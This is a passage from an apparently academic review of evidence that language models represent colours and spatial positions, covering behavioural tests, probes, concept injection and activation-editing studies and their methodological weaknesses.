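If a model uses the distances among colours or places, its answers should fit those distances. Anyone can check this by asking the model questions, even if its developer keeps its hidden states private. But a model can often reach the right answer in several ways, and only some of them involve a layout of colours or a map.

### Colours and directions in a rotated world

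Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model trained only on text can connect colour and direction words to positions in a space. For directions, the space was a grid of zeros with a single 1 in it, and the model had to name the position of the 1, for example "northeast". For colours, the space was RGB codes, which give the same amounts of red, green and blue as hex codes but in decimal numbers. They tested GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and four sizes of its much smaller predecessor, GPT-2. They didn't retrain the models, but gave them prompts containing labelled examples followed by an unlabelled one to complete.

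The easier version tested only directions. The prompt had 20 labelled grids covering all the direction words, and the model had to label a new grid. In the harder version, the examples covered only part of the space. The model might see grids labelled north, east and northeast, and then have to label one whose answer was south, west or southwest. For colour, the prompt had 63 examples, made up of the three primary colours, the three secondary colours and 57 shades close to red or another of these six. The model then had to name colours from elsewhere in the space, such as navy blue.

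A model could answer this test from memory, because the web is full of tables that pair colour names with RGB codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore repeated the test in rotated worlds. After a quarter turn, the prompt labels the right-hand edge of the grid "north" and the bottom edge "east". A model that has learned how the directions are related will infer that the left-hand edge is "south", while one that has only memorised that south is at the bottom will get it wrong. For colours, they rotated the whole set of 367 codes, so that each name got a new code but the distances between colours stayed the same.

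They also made scrambled worlds, in which each name got a random position. Knowing how colours or directions are related is no help there. A model that relies on memory should do well only in the true world, whereas one that relies on structure should do about equally well in the true and rotated worlds and badly in the scrambled one. These are the percentages of GPT-3's first answers that were right:

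| Task | True world | Rotated | Scrambled | Guessing among the relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass directions, words in the prompt | 43 | 46 | 18 | 13 |
| Left, right, top etc., words in the prompt | 45 | 44 | 16 | 16 |
| Compass directions, new words | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| Left, right, top etc., new words | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Colours, new region | 23 | 21 | 11 | 0 |

We would expect this pattern if the model's representations were structured. (The paper's text gives the colour score as over 40 per cent, but its results table gives 23 per cent.) On directions, the GPT-2 models did about as badly as random guessing. GPT-3's wrong colour answers also tended to be close to the right colour, such as "wine" for dark red. On average, its answers were 96 units from the right colour in RGB space, compared with 175 for a colour name picked at random.

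The colour result has a simpler explanation, though. Patel and Pavlick accepted any part of the correct name, so "blue" counted as correct for "navy blue", and the prompt always included blue. A program with no information about colour could find the example with the closest code and copy its name. Navy blue is (0, 0, 128), which is nearer to blue's (0, 0, 255) than to red's (255, 0, 0), so the program would often be right. It would do just as well after a rotation, which doesn't change the distances between codes, and it would fail in the scrambled world. Copying is probably not the whole explanation, because Patel and Pavlick found the same pattern, with lower scores, when they required the exact name. But they accept that roughly judging which numbers are close may be enough to tell these colours apart.

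Copying can't explain the harder direction test, since the prompt has no grid labelled "south" to copy from. GPT-3 must have used something it had learned about how the direction words are related. It may not have needed much, because knowing that north and south are opposites, as are east and west, is enough for most of the task, and these facts appear explicitly in many texts.

### Colour associations in people and GPT-3.5

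Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?*, a 2025 news report, describes a study in which Douglas Guilbeault, Ethan Nadler and their collaborators asked people and GPT-3.5 the same questions about colour. More than 500 men with normal vision and more than 150 colour-blind men chose which of a dozen colours best and least matched terms that included emotions, school subjects, numbers and made-up words. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 each question more than 100 times.

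For any given term, about 20 to 40 per cent of the men chose the same colour, compared with 8 per cent expected by chance. GPT-3.5 was also consistent, but its choices often differed from theirs. It linked "math" with blue more strongly than people did, but it linked the made-up word "gricker" with green, where people most often chose grey. It did worst on opposites, choosing purple as the opposite of "math" where people most often chose pink.

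Guilbeault concludes that the model has no clear idea of what an opposite colour is. However, the people's answers don't follow the colour wheel either. On the wheel, the opposite of blue is orange or yellow, not pink. The questions measure shared associations, which a model could learn or fail to learn without representing how alike any two colours are. The colour-blind men agreed more with the other men than with GPT-3.5, which the researchers take as a sign that even limited experience of colour matters. This is fairly weak evidence, since the two groups of men share much more than some colour vision. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so newer models may not make the same mistakes.

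### How far apart are two places?

Distances between places make a stricter test because the answers can be checked against a map. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) tested eight small open models on the distances, directions and borders between 506 electoral wards in the UK. It asked each question in two opposite forms, such as whether one ward is close to another and whether it is far from it, and counted a model as consistent when it got both right. On yes/no questions, random guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy and 25 per cent consistency. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55 and 26 per cent, while Qwen3-0.6B scored 50 and 0.6 per cent, as a model would if it gave nearly the same answer to every question. Llama did much better when choosing among three wards, with 72 per cent accuracy and 49 per cent consistency.

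What counted as "close" in the models' answers also seemed to change with the format of the question. Radouane and colleagues counted wards as close if they were less than about 48 km apart, but didn't give the models this limit. Llama's yes/no answers fitted a limit of about 17 km, and scoring them by that limit raised its accuracy on distance from 62 to 70 per cent. When Llama had three wards to choose from, its answers fitted a limit of 43 km, and the answers of five of the other seven models fitted limits between 43 and 45 km.

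That doesn't rule out a map, because people also use "close" differently depending on what they are comparing. The models also did no better when the questions included the measurements and defined "close", so at least some of their mistakes must have a cause other than not knowing where the wards are. Radouane and colleagues treat such answers as a limited guide to what a model understands.

Larger models can score almost perfectly on distances, but this too can mislead, because the task may not require any knowledge of geography. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models without outside tools. Given two pairs of coordinates, GPT-5.1 scored 99.9 per cent on the distance between them (100 minus the average percentage error), which takes only the great-circle formula and careful arithmetic. Asked which city was at given coordinates, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right only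 23 per cent of the time.

The city question is hard. For a point beside Porto, the expected answer was Canidelo, which many people with a good mental map of Portugal couldn't name. Models that got such questions wrong often named a more famous city in the right country or region. Truong and colleagues also found that small changes to the coordinates did little harm to performance, and they take this as evidence against memorisation. Still, being able to calculate distances is separate from knowing where places are.

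### What a right answer leaves open

A correct answer to "How far is London from Paris?" is weak evidence that a model represents where the two cities are. Many web pages give the distance, about 344 km, and the model could have memorised it from one of them.

*GPSBench* draws on 18,196 locations, which make about 166 million pairs. A model can't have memorised the distance for every pair from text, because nobody has written most of them down. But it could calculate them with a formula if it had learned the coordinates of all 18,196 locations. It would then be treating latitude as a position on the globe, at least in its arithmetic. Even so, it might recall the coordinates as separate facts, like population figures, and not use the hidden states in which a probe finds a map.

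Mistakes can be more revealing than correct answers. If a model's map had Oslo in the wrong place, its distances from Oslo to other cities would be wrong in matching ways. Separately stored sentences would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But a model that calculated distances from wrong coordinates for Oslo would make the same mistakes, so even matching mistakes don't show which hidden states an answer came from. Human behaviour is similarly ambiguous. Gatti et al. mention evidence that people finding their way around rely heavily on associations rather than distances.

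### Places left out of the training text

Researchers can reduce the problem of stored sentences by asking about places left out of the training text. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, did this with descriptions from Airbnb listings, such as "Five-minute walk from the beach". They divided Los Angeles into squares about half a kilometre across and London into squares just over a kilometre across, held back a fifth of the squares, and trained three open models to describe locations in the rest. They tested memory with locations from the training data, and what they call spatial generalisation with locations in the held-back squares.

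In one version, the model received each location as text, such as (34.062403, −118.372775). In another, it received a continuous code of 144 numbers that was similar for nearby places. Text coordinates were generally best for memory, but the continuous code did slightly better in the held-back squares. For gpt-oss-20b in Los Angeles, the similarity between the model's descriptions and the hosts' fell from 0.558 to 0.533 with text coordinates, but only from 0.556 to 0.552 with the code. The code's advantage was less than half as large for the other two models. Both versions beat copying descriptions from the four nearest training locations, which scored 0.521.

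So these models can do more than repeat what they have read about the nearest places. But the gaps they had to fill were small, and the continuous code gave them the geometry directly, whereas an ordinary language model has to work it out from names and digits. Before this training, two of the three models' descriptions of the cities were worse than descriptions picked at random.

Chu and colleagues also asked versions of Gemma, one of the three models, for the distance from seven held-back locations to Los Angeles airport. These are the answers in miles:

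| Straight-line distance | With text coordinates | With the continuous code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 7.3 | 15 | 10 |
| 9.6 | 15 | 20 |
| 14.0 | 20 | 18 |
| 14.0 | 30 | 25 |
| 18.0 | 25 | 25 |
| 21.3 | 25 | 24 |

Every estimate is too high. Chu and colleagues suggest that the models picked up a bias towards travel distance, because hosts often describe how far it is to drive. They didn't test this, and they had only seven locations. The bias also can't explain why the text version put a place 1.3 miles from the airport at 15 miles. This explanation is more plausible for the continuous code, where the estimates were 1.1 to 2.1 times the straight-line distance. If it is right, the model learned a real kind of distance, travel distance, and a comparison with the straight-line map would understate what the model knows.

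*KilometerVision* (2026) makes a test out of the difference between the two distances. Models that can process video watch a walking tour and estimate the straight-line distance from its start to its end. In research on human navigation, doing this after seeing only longer routes is the ultimate test of a mental map, since nobody can read the answer off the distances walked. (Researchers have also used behaviour to test for a map in a model trained on taxi routes.)

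### Reports of injected concepts

A model might also be able to report on its own hidden states, but a model that writes "I am picturing orange between red and yellow" may only be producing what a person would write. To check a report, researchers need an independent way to know what the hidden state represents. One way is to insert a known representation themselves.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey, who studies the internals of language models at Anthropic, tested whether a model can notice changes to its hidden states, using a form of steering called concept injection. The direction for lightning, for example, is the model's hidden state just before it answers "Tell me about lightning", minus the average for many other words. Lindsey adds this direction to the hidden states in an unrelated conversation, tells the model that someone may have planted a thought, and asks whether it notices one. Claude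 Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about a fifth of trials. In some of these, it reported an injected thought before the concept had affected anything it wrote, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own text.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of the hidden state that makes such reports possible. Their method averages the effect of a small change at one layer on the final hidden states:

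$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final hidden state at the same or a later token. Averaging over 1,000 passages of text removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the table that turns final hidden states into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the direction for "lightning" makes the model more disposed to write "lightning", now or later.

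When the researchers injected such a direction into a user's message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the concept in most trials. Injecting the "lightning" direction made the model write the word only where it reported what it had detected, not elsewhere in its answer. In another test, the model silently chose a sport and then named it. It had chosen soccer, but it answered "Rugby" after the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one.

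They then split the full direction for each concept into a remainder and a part made from a few of these word directions. The word part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent. A hidden state can therefore contain a lot of information about a concept that the model can't readily report.

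### Countries and colours in the shared workspace

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compare these word directions to a global workspace. The term comes from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes available for speech and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many separate processes. The researchers claim that many later parts of the model can use the same representation, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

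The places the researchers tested were countries. In several prompts about France, they replaced the France direction with the China direction in the same way each time, and the model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, the new answer ranked first in 76 cases, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

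This is good evidence that later layers use the state as a representation of a particular country. It isn't evidence that they use it as a location, because a list of facts about China would supply all three answers, and none of the prompts required the model to work out how far China is from anywhere.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model treats countries as categories. They mixed the starting vectors of two country names in varying proportions and put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it tended to stay close to one country or the other and switch suddenly between them. This isn't evidence against the model having a map, because a mixture of two names isn't a place halfway between two countries. But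 if an experimenter moves a hidden state gradually from orange towards red, later layers may similarly push it back to one colour or the other.

Their evidence on colour is thinner. On one question, the strongest word directions in successive layers were "color", then "Mars", then "red", which was the answer. The model apparently reached "red" through "Mars", which it never mentioned. This shows that a colour word was available for the model to report, but it doesn't test whether the model treats red as closer to orange than to green.

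### Reporting and using

A model may use information that it isn't in a position to report. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 text broken into lines and asked it to continue. It broke its own lines at about the right length, so it must have tracked their length in some form. But no number words appeared among the strongest word directions, and replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When they asked the model how long a line was, number words did appear among the strongest directions, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

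A model can also have a reportable state without using it for the current task. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, the direction for "Spanish" was active whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, and changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. It must have been using something other than the "Spanish" direction for those two tasks.

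A model could use hue to choose its words without being able to report the hue. It could also truthfully report that it was "thinking of orange" while a different part of the hidden state determined which colours it treated as similar. A correct report is evidence that the later process producing the report can use the state it describes, but it doesn't show that the processes answering other questions about colour use that state too.

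The method is also limited for colour and distance because it finds directions only for single tokens. It can find one for "red" and one for "France", but none for a shade a third of the way from red to orange or for a point 200 km east of Paris. If a model did represent colours or places by their positions, the method could miss much of that representation. The poor results for number words raise the same doubt, because Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or just represents them in directions that don't match the words.

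## Editing spatial representations in language models

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped one country for another, and Gurnee and Tegmark silenced single neurons, but neither edit moved a place on a map. Several other studies have tried to move places, mostly by pushing hidden states along a direction that tracks latitude or longitude.

### Pushing cities towards and away from their true positions

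Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, worked with two fairly small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities and then used the probes to calculate the edits. If $f$ is the probe, $y$ the city's true coordinates and $L$ the probe's error, each step changes the hidden state $h$ to

$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L(f(h_t), y)}{\partial h_t}.$$

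This moves the state in the direction that reduces the error fastest, so repeated steps bring the probe's prediction closer to the city's true position. Changing the minus to a plus moves the prediction further away.

In one of two tests, researchers trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. They then edited the city's representation in an intermediate layer, let the later layers run as usual, and gave the last layer's output to the classifier. The classifier's accuracy rose when the edits moved cities' representations towards their true coordinates and fell when they moved them away. Adding random noise did not change its accuracy.

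The classifier, however, is outside the model, like a probe. A change made halfway through the model can persist to the last layer even if nothing in between uses it. The classifier can then detect the change because coordinates help predict countries. The test shows that the change reaches the last layer, but not that it affects what the model writes.

Chen and colleagues also pushed GPT-Neo's hidden state for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. These changes make geographical sense, with neighbouring Brazil gaining even though the edit aimed only at Buenos Aires. But the classifier still predicted Japan, probably because it relied mostly on parts of the hidden state that the edit hadn't changed.

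The other test used the model's own output. GPT-Neo had to continue a sentence saying that a city "is located in the country of", and the researchers edited the last token of the city's name at layer 12, in 80 steps. Chen and colleagues report these changes:

| Measure | Towards the true coordinates | Away from them |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.0018 | −0.4959 |
| Correct country among the top five | +0.0035 | −0.6984 |
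| Score of the correct country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

(One graph's caption pairs some of these numbers differently, but the text supports this reading.) The improvement is about two more correct answers in a thousand, and it is statistically reliable, since it recurred when the experiment was repeated 100 times. In the other direction, accuracy fell from about half to nearly zero.

We would expect this asymmetry if the model uses the coordinates. If its states for most cities are already roughly right, there is little to correct, whereas wrong coordinates should lead it to give wrong countries. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do.

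Plain damage would produce the same asymmetry, because the two pushes can differ enormously in size. With a linear probe and a squared error, each step towards the truth multiplies the error in a coordinate by $1-k$, and each step away multiplies it by $1+k$, where $k$ depends on the probe. Suppose $k$ is 0.1 and the probe starts 5 degrees out. After 80 steps towards the truth, the error is about a thousandth of a degree. After 80 steps away, it is over 10,000 degrees, when no real latitude exceeds 90. A hidden state that far from normal could ruin almost any answer. (The pushes need not be this unequal. Chen and colleagues also tried an error based on distance around the globe, which can't grow beyond half the Earth's circumference.)

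A random push of the same size would help separate the two explanations, but the only random control reported is for the classifier. It would also help to know what GPT-Neo wrote instead of the correct country. Countries close to the false position would suggest the model was using the coordinates, while unrelated words would suggest the push had damaged it.

Williams also objects that Chen and colleagues scored GPT-Neo against the true country rather than the most probable next word, although GPT-Neo had learned only to predict text. For well-known cities, the true country and the most probable next word should rarely differ. A bigger limitation is that the task requires only the name of a country, so even a perfect result would not show that the model uses distances.

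### How an edit can mislead

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, warn that most conceivable edits create hidden states that no real input produces. Large edits have a further effect, because most language models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each attention and MLP step. Adding a long vector therefore shrinks everything else in the state. If the added vector is at right angles to the state and $c$ times as long, the original contents reach the next step at

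$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}$$

of their former strength. That is 97 per cent for $c = 0.25$, 71 per cent for $c = 1$ and 24 per cent for $c = 4$. At the highest of these strengths, the model loses most of what it had computed about the sentence, whichever direction the researcher chose.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered models towards concepts such as "Paris" and "piano" at different strengths. The effect grew with strength at first, peaked at a low or middling value, and then shrank as the output deteriorated. The usual way of setting the strength was unreliable, since the same nominal strength displaced the hidden state by 12 to 27 per cent of its length in five Qwen3 models. Forcing a single neuron that responded to a concept to stay active made the output worse without turning it towards the concept.

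An edit can also affect the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a hidden state $h$ has two numbers. The first is latitude, 1 for northern cities and −1 for southern ones, and no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every city, but the model's answer would change if it were anything else. The direction $v = (1, 1)$ works perfectly as a probe, because $h \cdot v$ is 1 for every northern city and −1 for every southern one. Adding $v$ to $h$ also changes the answer, but only because it makes the second number nonzero.

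Replacing a southern city's component along $v$ with a northern city's changes the state from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The answer changes because the second number is no longer 0. The model appears to use latitude, but only because the edit has moved latitude into a number that never carries it in ordinary text. Patching doesn't prevent this, even though the new component comes from a real city.

Conversely, an edit may fail even though the model does use latitude, because the direction that best predicts latitude need not be the one that later layers use. Suppose the model's state consists of two numbers. The first is latitude plus some disturbance, such as how formal the text is, and the second is the disturbance alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The later layers might use only the first number, which is less accurate but simpler. The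 smallest edit that raises the probe's prediction by 10 degrees adds (5, −5), so the later layers receive only half the intended change. In a state with thousands of numbers, the shortfall can be much greater.

Pushing by the same amount in a random direction shows how much damage any push of that size would do. As in the earlier example of hue and frequency, it wouldn't reveal either of the other two problems.

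### Turning a coordinate up and down

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, made more careful edits. They studied properties such as birth year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude, mainly in Llama 2. For each property, they collected the model's hidden states for 1,000 well-known people or places, along with its numerical answers. They then fitted directions in the hidden states to these answers, including the wrong ones, because they wanted to explain the model's output, not the true values.

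The directions came from partial least squares, which looks for directions along which the hidden states and the answers vary together. In the example with the disturbance, this method would choose (1, 0), the direction in which northern and southern cities actually differ, as long as the disturbance is unrelated to latitude. It would also pick up anything correlated with latitude, such as climate. The strength of the edits was limited to the range seen in the training examples. This is a sensible precaution, but adding the maximum to a state already at the top of the range still takes it outside that range.

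They then edited the states of 100 new people or places at 80 different strengths, and calculated the rank correlation between the strength and the model's answer. It is 1 if every increase in strength raises the answer. For the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 they report the following figures:

| Property | Fit of the regression (R²) | Rank correlation, strength and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
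| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |

A linear formula predicts the model's longitude answers well, but editing longitude has only a moderate effect. A linear formula predicts elevation answers less well, yet editing elevation has a stronger effect. How well researchers can decode a property is evidently a poor guide to how well they can edit it. Longitude poses an extra difficulty because it jumps from 180 to −180, though this affects few places.

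The rank correlation also doesn't show how uneven the changes are. The model correctly said that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. When Heinzerling and Inui increased the strength of the edit along one direction in equal steps, the answer rose by 27, 0, 28, 7, 4, 0 and 44 years, ending at 2012. The rank correlation for this direction was still 0.98, because the years were almost always in the right order. An edit to the population of Zittau, a small German town, changed the answer from 40,000 to 1.3 billion, roughly the population of China, and then to 7.5 billion, roughly that of the world. The model seems to jump between numbers that are common in text.

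A model that used distances would change its answers by about the right amount. These edits show only that the order is often right.

The edits also affected properties they weren't meant to change. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was much smaller (0.65 against 0.53). Some of this is reasonable, since someone born later will usually die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suspect that some directions represent larger or smaller numbers in general. An edit that seems to move a city east may partly be making the model output a bigger number. They asked the models only for numbers, so their results don't show whether moving a city east also changes which cities or country the model places it near or in.

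### Which place is further north?

Asking the model to compare two places is a better test, because it has to use the latitude, not just repeat it. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3-8B questions such as whether Cairo's latitude is higher than Jerusalem's. They moved the hidden state at the end of the second name along the main direction from a partial least squares fit, and counted how often the answer flipped between yes and no. As a control, they moved the state in a random direction.

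For questions about who was born or died first, the fitted direction flipped clearly more answers than the random one. For latitude the gap was narrower, and El-Shangiti and colleagues accept that the direction may not matter there. But the model could hardly do the task in the first place, getting only 56 per cent of the latitude comparisons right with the best of ten prompts, where guessing would give 50. It could often state a latitude correctly when asked, with a best score of 72 per cent, and the comparisons used only places whose latitudes it had got right.

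So the model could recite two latitudes and still be unable to tell which was higher. This is some evidence that it doesn't use latitude as a position, but the yes/no format may partly explain the failure. Radouane and colleagues found that a similar Llama model did much better on questions about places when it could choose among several options. Errors in the questions may also have contributed. The paper's sample answer to the question about Cairo is "Yes", although Jerusalem is nearly two degrees further north.

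The measure also has a weakness, because it counts every changed answer, whether or not the change fits the direction of the edit. If a model uses latitude, shifting the second city's representation north should change answers only from "yes, the first is further north" to "no", but an edit that damages the model's internal state could change answers both ways.

The edits worked only in roughly the first half of the layers. Attention copies information from the name to later tokens, and after that, changing the state at the name has little effect on the answer. The failure of edits in later layers therefore doesn't mean that the model has stopped using the information.

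### Separate facts or one position

Huang and colleagues designed *RAVEL* to test whether an edit can change one property of something without changing the rest. It covers 3,552 cities, with the country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude of each. The researcher takes the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the continent, replaces Paris's version with Tokyo's, and asks where Paris is. The model should now say Asia, but it should still say that people in Paris speak French. The score for each property is

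$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}),$$

where Cause is how often the edited property takes its new value and Iso is how often the other properties keep their old ones.

This is a strong test of precision, and the new values all come from real inputs. For location, though, a high score would be evidence against a map. Suppose an edit changes Paris's latitude to Tokyo's and leaves the longitude unchanged, which places Paris in Algeria. A model that worked out the country from the position would now output Algeria. Huang and colleagues would mark that answer wrong, but would give full marks to a model that still output France because it stored the latitude and the country as unrelated facts.

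*MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, uses the *RAVEL* cities to test edits of country, continent and language, but not latitude or longitude. It reports that researchers can generally separate the three attributes it tests. If an edit can make the model place Paris in Asia but still in France, the model must store at least these two facts separately. The model could also have a map, just as a person who can picture where Paris is might remember that it is in France without doing so.

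Work by Wu and colleagues shows that decoding spatial representations is far more advanced than editing them. They recovered latitude and longitude from all 17 models they tested, with up to 72 billion weights, at R² values between 0.43 and 0.68. However, they edited concepts rather than coordinates. Steering a model towards "Paris" turned a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower, which changes the story's topic and requires no information about where Paris is.

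### Space or the word for it

Other studies have edited how models represent the positions of objects described in a text. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) used sentences such as "The cup is above the table", with six relations and about 60 objects. Probes identified the relation almost perfectly from the hidden states of a small Llama-3.2 model, which is unsurprising because each sentence contains the relation word.

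They also tested whether the relations combine like directions in space. They added the average hidden state for "above" to the average for "right" and measured the angle between the sum and the average for "diagonally above and to the right". Over four such combinations, the mean cosine of this angle was 0.40 in the full hidden states, or about 67 degrees. After they projected the states onto two dimensions, it was 0.99, or about 6 degrees.

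The two dimensions come from the probes' directions for "above", "below", "left" and "right", so the projection discards almost everything except what distinguishes these words. Random directions in a plane would be very unlikely to match this closely in all four cases, so using few dimensions doesn't explain the 0.99. But "diagonally above and to the right" contains both "above" and "right", so a state that recorded only which words had occurred would give the same result.

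The projection can also hide differences that matter. "In front" and "behind" should point in opposite directions. On a scale where 1 means exactly opposite, they scored 0.11 at layer 24 in the full hidden states and 0.995 after the projection. "Left" and "right" already scored 0.96 before the projection, which is much more convincing.

Tehenan and colleagues asked the model where the object was and added one of the projected directions to the hidden state of the final token, just before the model answered. They counted an edit as successful if the answer contained the expected word. Edits succeeded in all 100 trials for each of "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind", or 74.3 per cent overall. They suggest that "in front of" is harder because it consists of several tokens, but that doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did so much worse.

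The model predicts its next word from the final token, so an edit there could make the word "above" more likely without changing the position the model represents. The researchers don't report a comparison with a random direction, or how often the model would have given the right word without an edit. Better evidence of a changed position would be an answer that follows from the new position but uses different words. If the cup is now above the table, the model should say that the table is the lower of the two. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes an edit of this kind in a model trained on taxi routes, where changing the taxi's encoded position should change which turn the model predicts next.

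### Edits during spatial puzzles

Puzzles avoid part of this problem because the question doesn't directly state the relation the model has to find. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds. In one, the model reads a chain of statements such as "D is behind C" and works out how two objects are related. In another, it tracks which way someone is facing after a series of turns. In the third, it calculates a final position after a series of moves, rotations and reflections. The model chooses one of four lettered answers, so random guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time.

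In English, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 49 per cent of the questions about relations, 28 per cent of those about facing directions and 62 per cent of those about final positions. Llama-3-8B scored at most 4 per cent on any type of question, probably because it usually didn't answer with a letter.

An and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the hidden states into features, then ablated the features that contributed most to the spatial answers. They report that accuracy fell by 29 per cent for facing directions and 14.5 per cent for final positions, while ablating non-spatial features had a negligible effect. That comparison makes it less likely that general damage to the model caused the drops, but the 29 per cent figure has serious problems.

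No model got more than 28 per cent of the facing directions right, so accuracy can't have fallen by 29 percentage points. If the figure is a proportion of the original score, accuracy fell from 28 per cent to about 20, a loss of some 16 questions out of 200. Removing information should at worst reduce a model to guessing, but 20 per cent is below the score expected from guessing. The difference could be due to chance or to the model starting to favour certain letters. The probes also found almost no trace of the facing direction in any layer. An and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't seem to represent it in a form that edits could manipulate, which is hard to reconcile with the ablation result.

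The 14.5 per cent is more believable, because the model could do that task. Whichever way we read the figure, accuracy stayed well above guessing. But the task is largely arithmetic on coordinates, and many of the model's mistakes were arithmetical. Features that respond to certain ranges of coordinates might therefore represent numbers rather than space. The autoencoders were also trained on little data, about three tokens of text for each of their 114,688 features.

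In their patching experiment, An and colleagues reversed one step of a final-position puzzle, for example from "move left" to "move right", and copied hidden states from the new puzzle into a run of the old one. The output shifted towards the new puzzle's answer. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal in the last layers. The probes also performed best in intermediate layers, so they conclude that the model builds up spatial information in the middle layers but fails to carry it through to the answer.

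The weak effect in the last layers is poor evidence for this. After the last layer, the model's answer depends only on the final token's hidden state, so copying that state from the new puzzle would reproduce its answer every time. The effect can be minimal only if the researchers copied the states of earlier tokens, which no longer matter by then, or if both puzzles mostly led to the same letter. Their layer numbers are also questionable, since they report that the probes did best at layer 31 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has only 28 layers.

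The strong effect in the middle layers is better evidence that the model uses something there, but it doesn't show what that is. The researchers copied whole hidden states, which would have carried over the word "right" along with any change of position. Their graph for this result shows how much the hidden states changed, not how much the answers changed.

They also found that different kinds of puzzle shared only 12 to 18 per cent of their spatial features, and they contrast this with the maps in animal brains, which serve many tasks at once. If Qwen had one general representation of space, we would expect more overlap. But they seem to have trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of puzzle, and separate autoencoders can split the same information into different features.

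## Editing colour representations

No study seems to have shifted a colour's representation by a measured amount inside a text-only language model and then checked whether the model's answers about colour changed to match. Abdou and colleagues only read colours out of their models, and Loyola and colleagues left edits to future work. One experiment on a text model comes fairly close. The rest of the evidence comes from models that handle images and a tiny network that only reproduces colours.

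Most of these experiments are label swaps, in which the researcher replaces the model's representation of red with that of blue and counts how often the model then names blue. A model could pass this test with only a list of colour names. That would not be enough for a measured shift, in which the researcher changes the represented hue by a known amount, say 20 degrees, and checks whether the hue in the output changes by about 20 degrees too.

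### Stepping through the hues in Llama

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B about 900 prompts of the form "The hex code … is for the color" and saved the last token's hidden state at layer 19. The states lay on a curved surface, and hue varied around it. The researchers sorted the states by hue into five to ten groups, averaged each group, and took evenly spaced points on the straight line from each average to the next. They then pushed one prompt's hidden state towards each of these points and recorded the probabilities of seven next words, from "red" to "purple". They report that the output changed smoothly and predictably.

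This is good evidence that the edited part of the hidden state affects which colour word comes next. It is much weaker evidence about how the colours are laid out, because the researchers chose the order of the averages. Even if the model's colours were arranged at random, with red beside green and far from orange, moving from the red average to the orange one and then to the yellow one would still tend to produce "red", "orange" and "yellow" in that order. The prompts also have the same weakness as Singh and Chopra's, because a hex code is already a set of colour coordinates.

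The result of an edit also depends on the route it takes between two hidden states. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two routes between days of the week, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Edits along the curve on which the hidden states lie shifted probability steadily from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Edits along a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours, because the line cuts through the inside of the curve. On a ring of hues, a straight line from red to cyan would cut through the middle, where there are no vivid colours. So an edit that skips the colours in between doesn't show that the model lacks a ring, and an edit that produces them in order may do so because of the route.

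### Swapping colours in vision-language models

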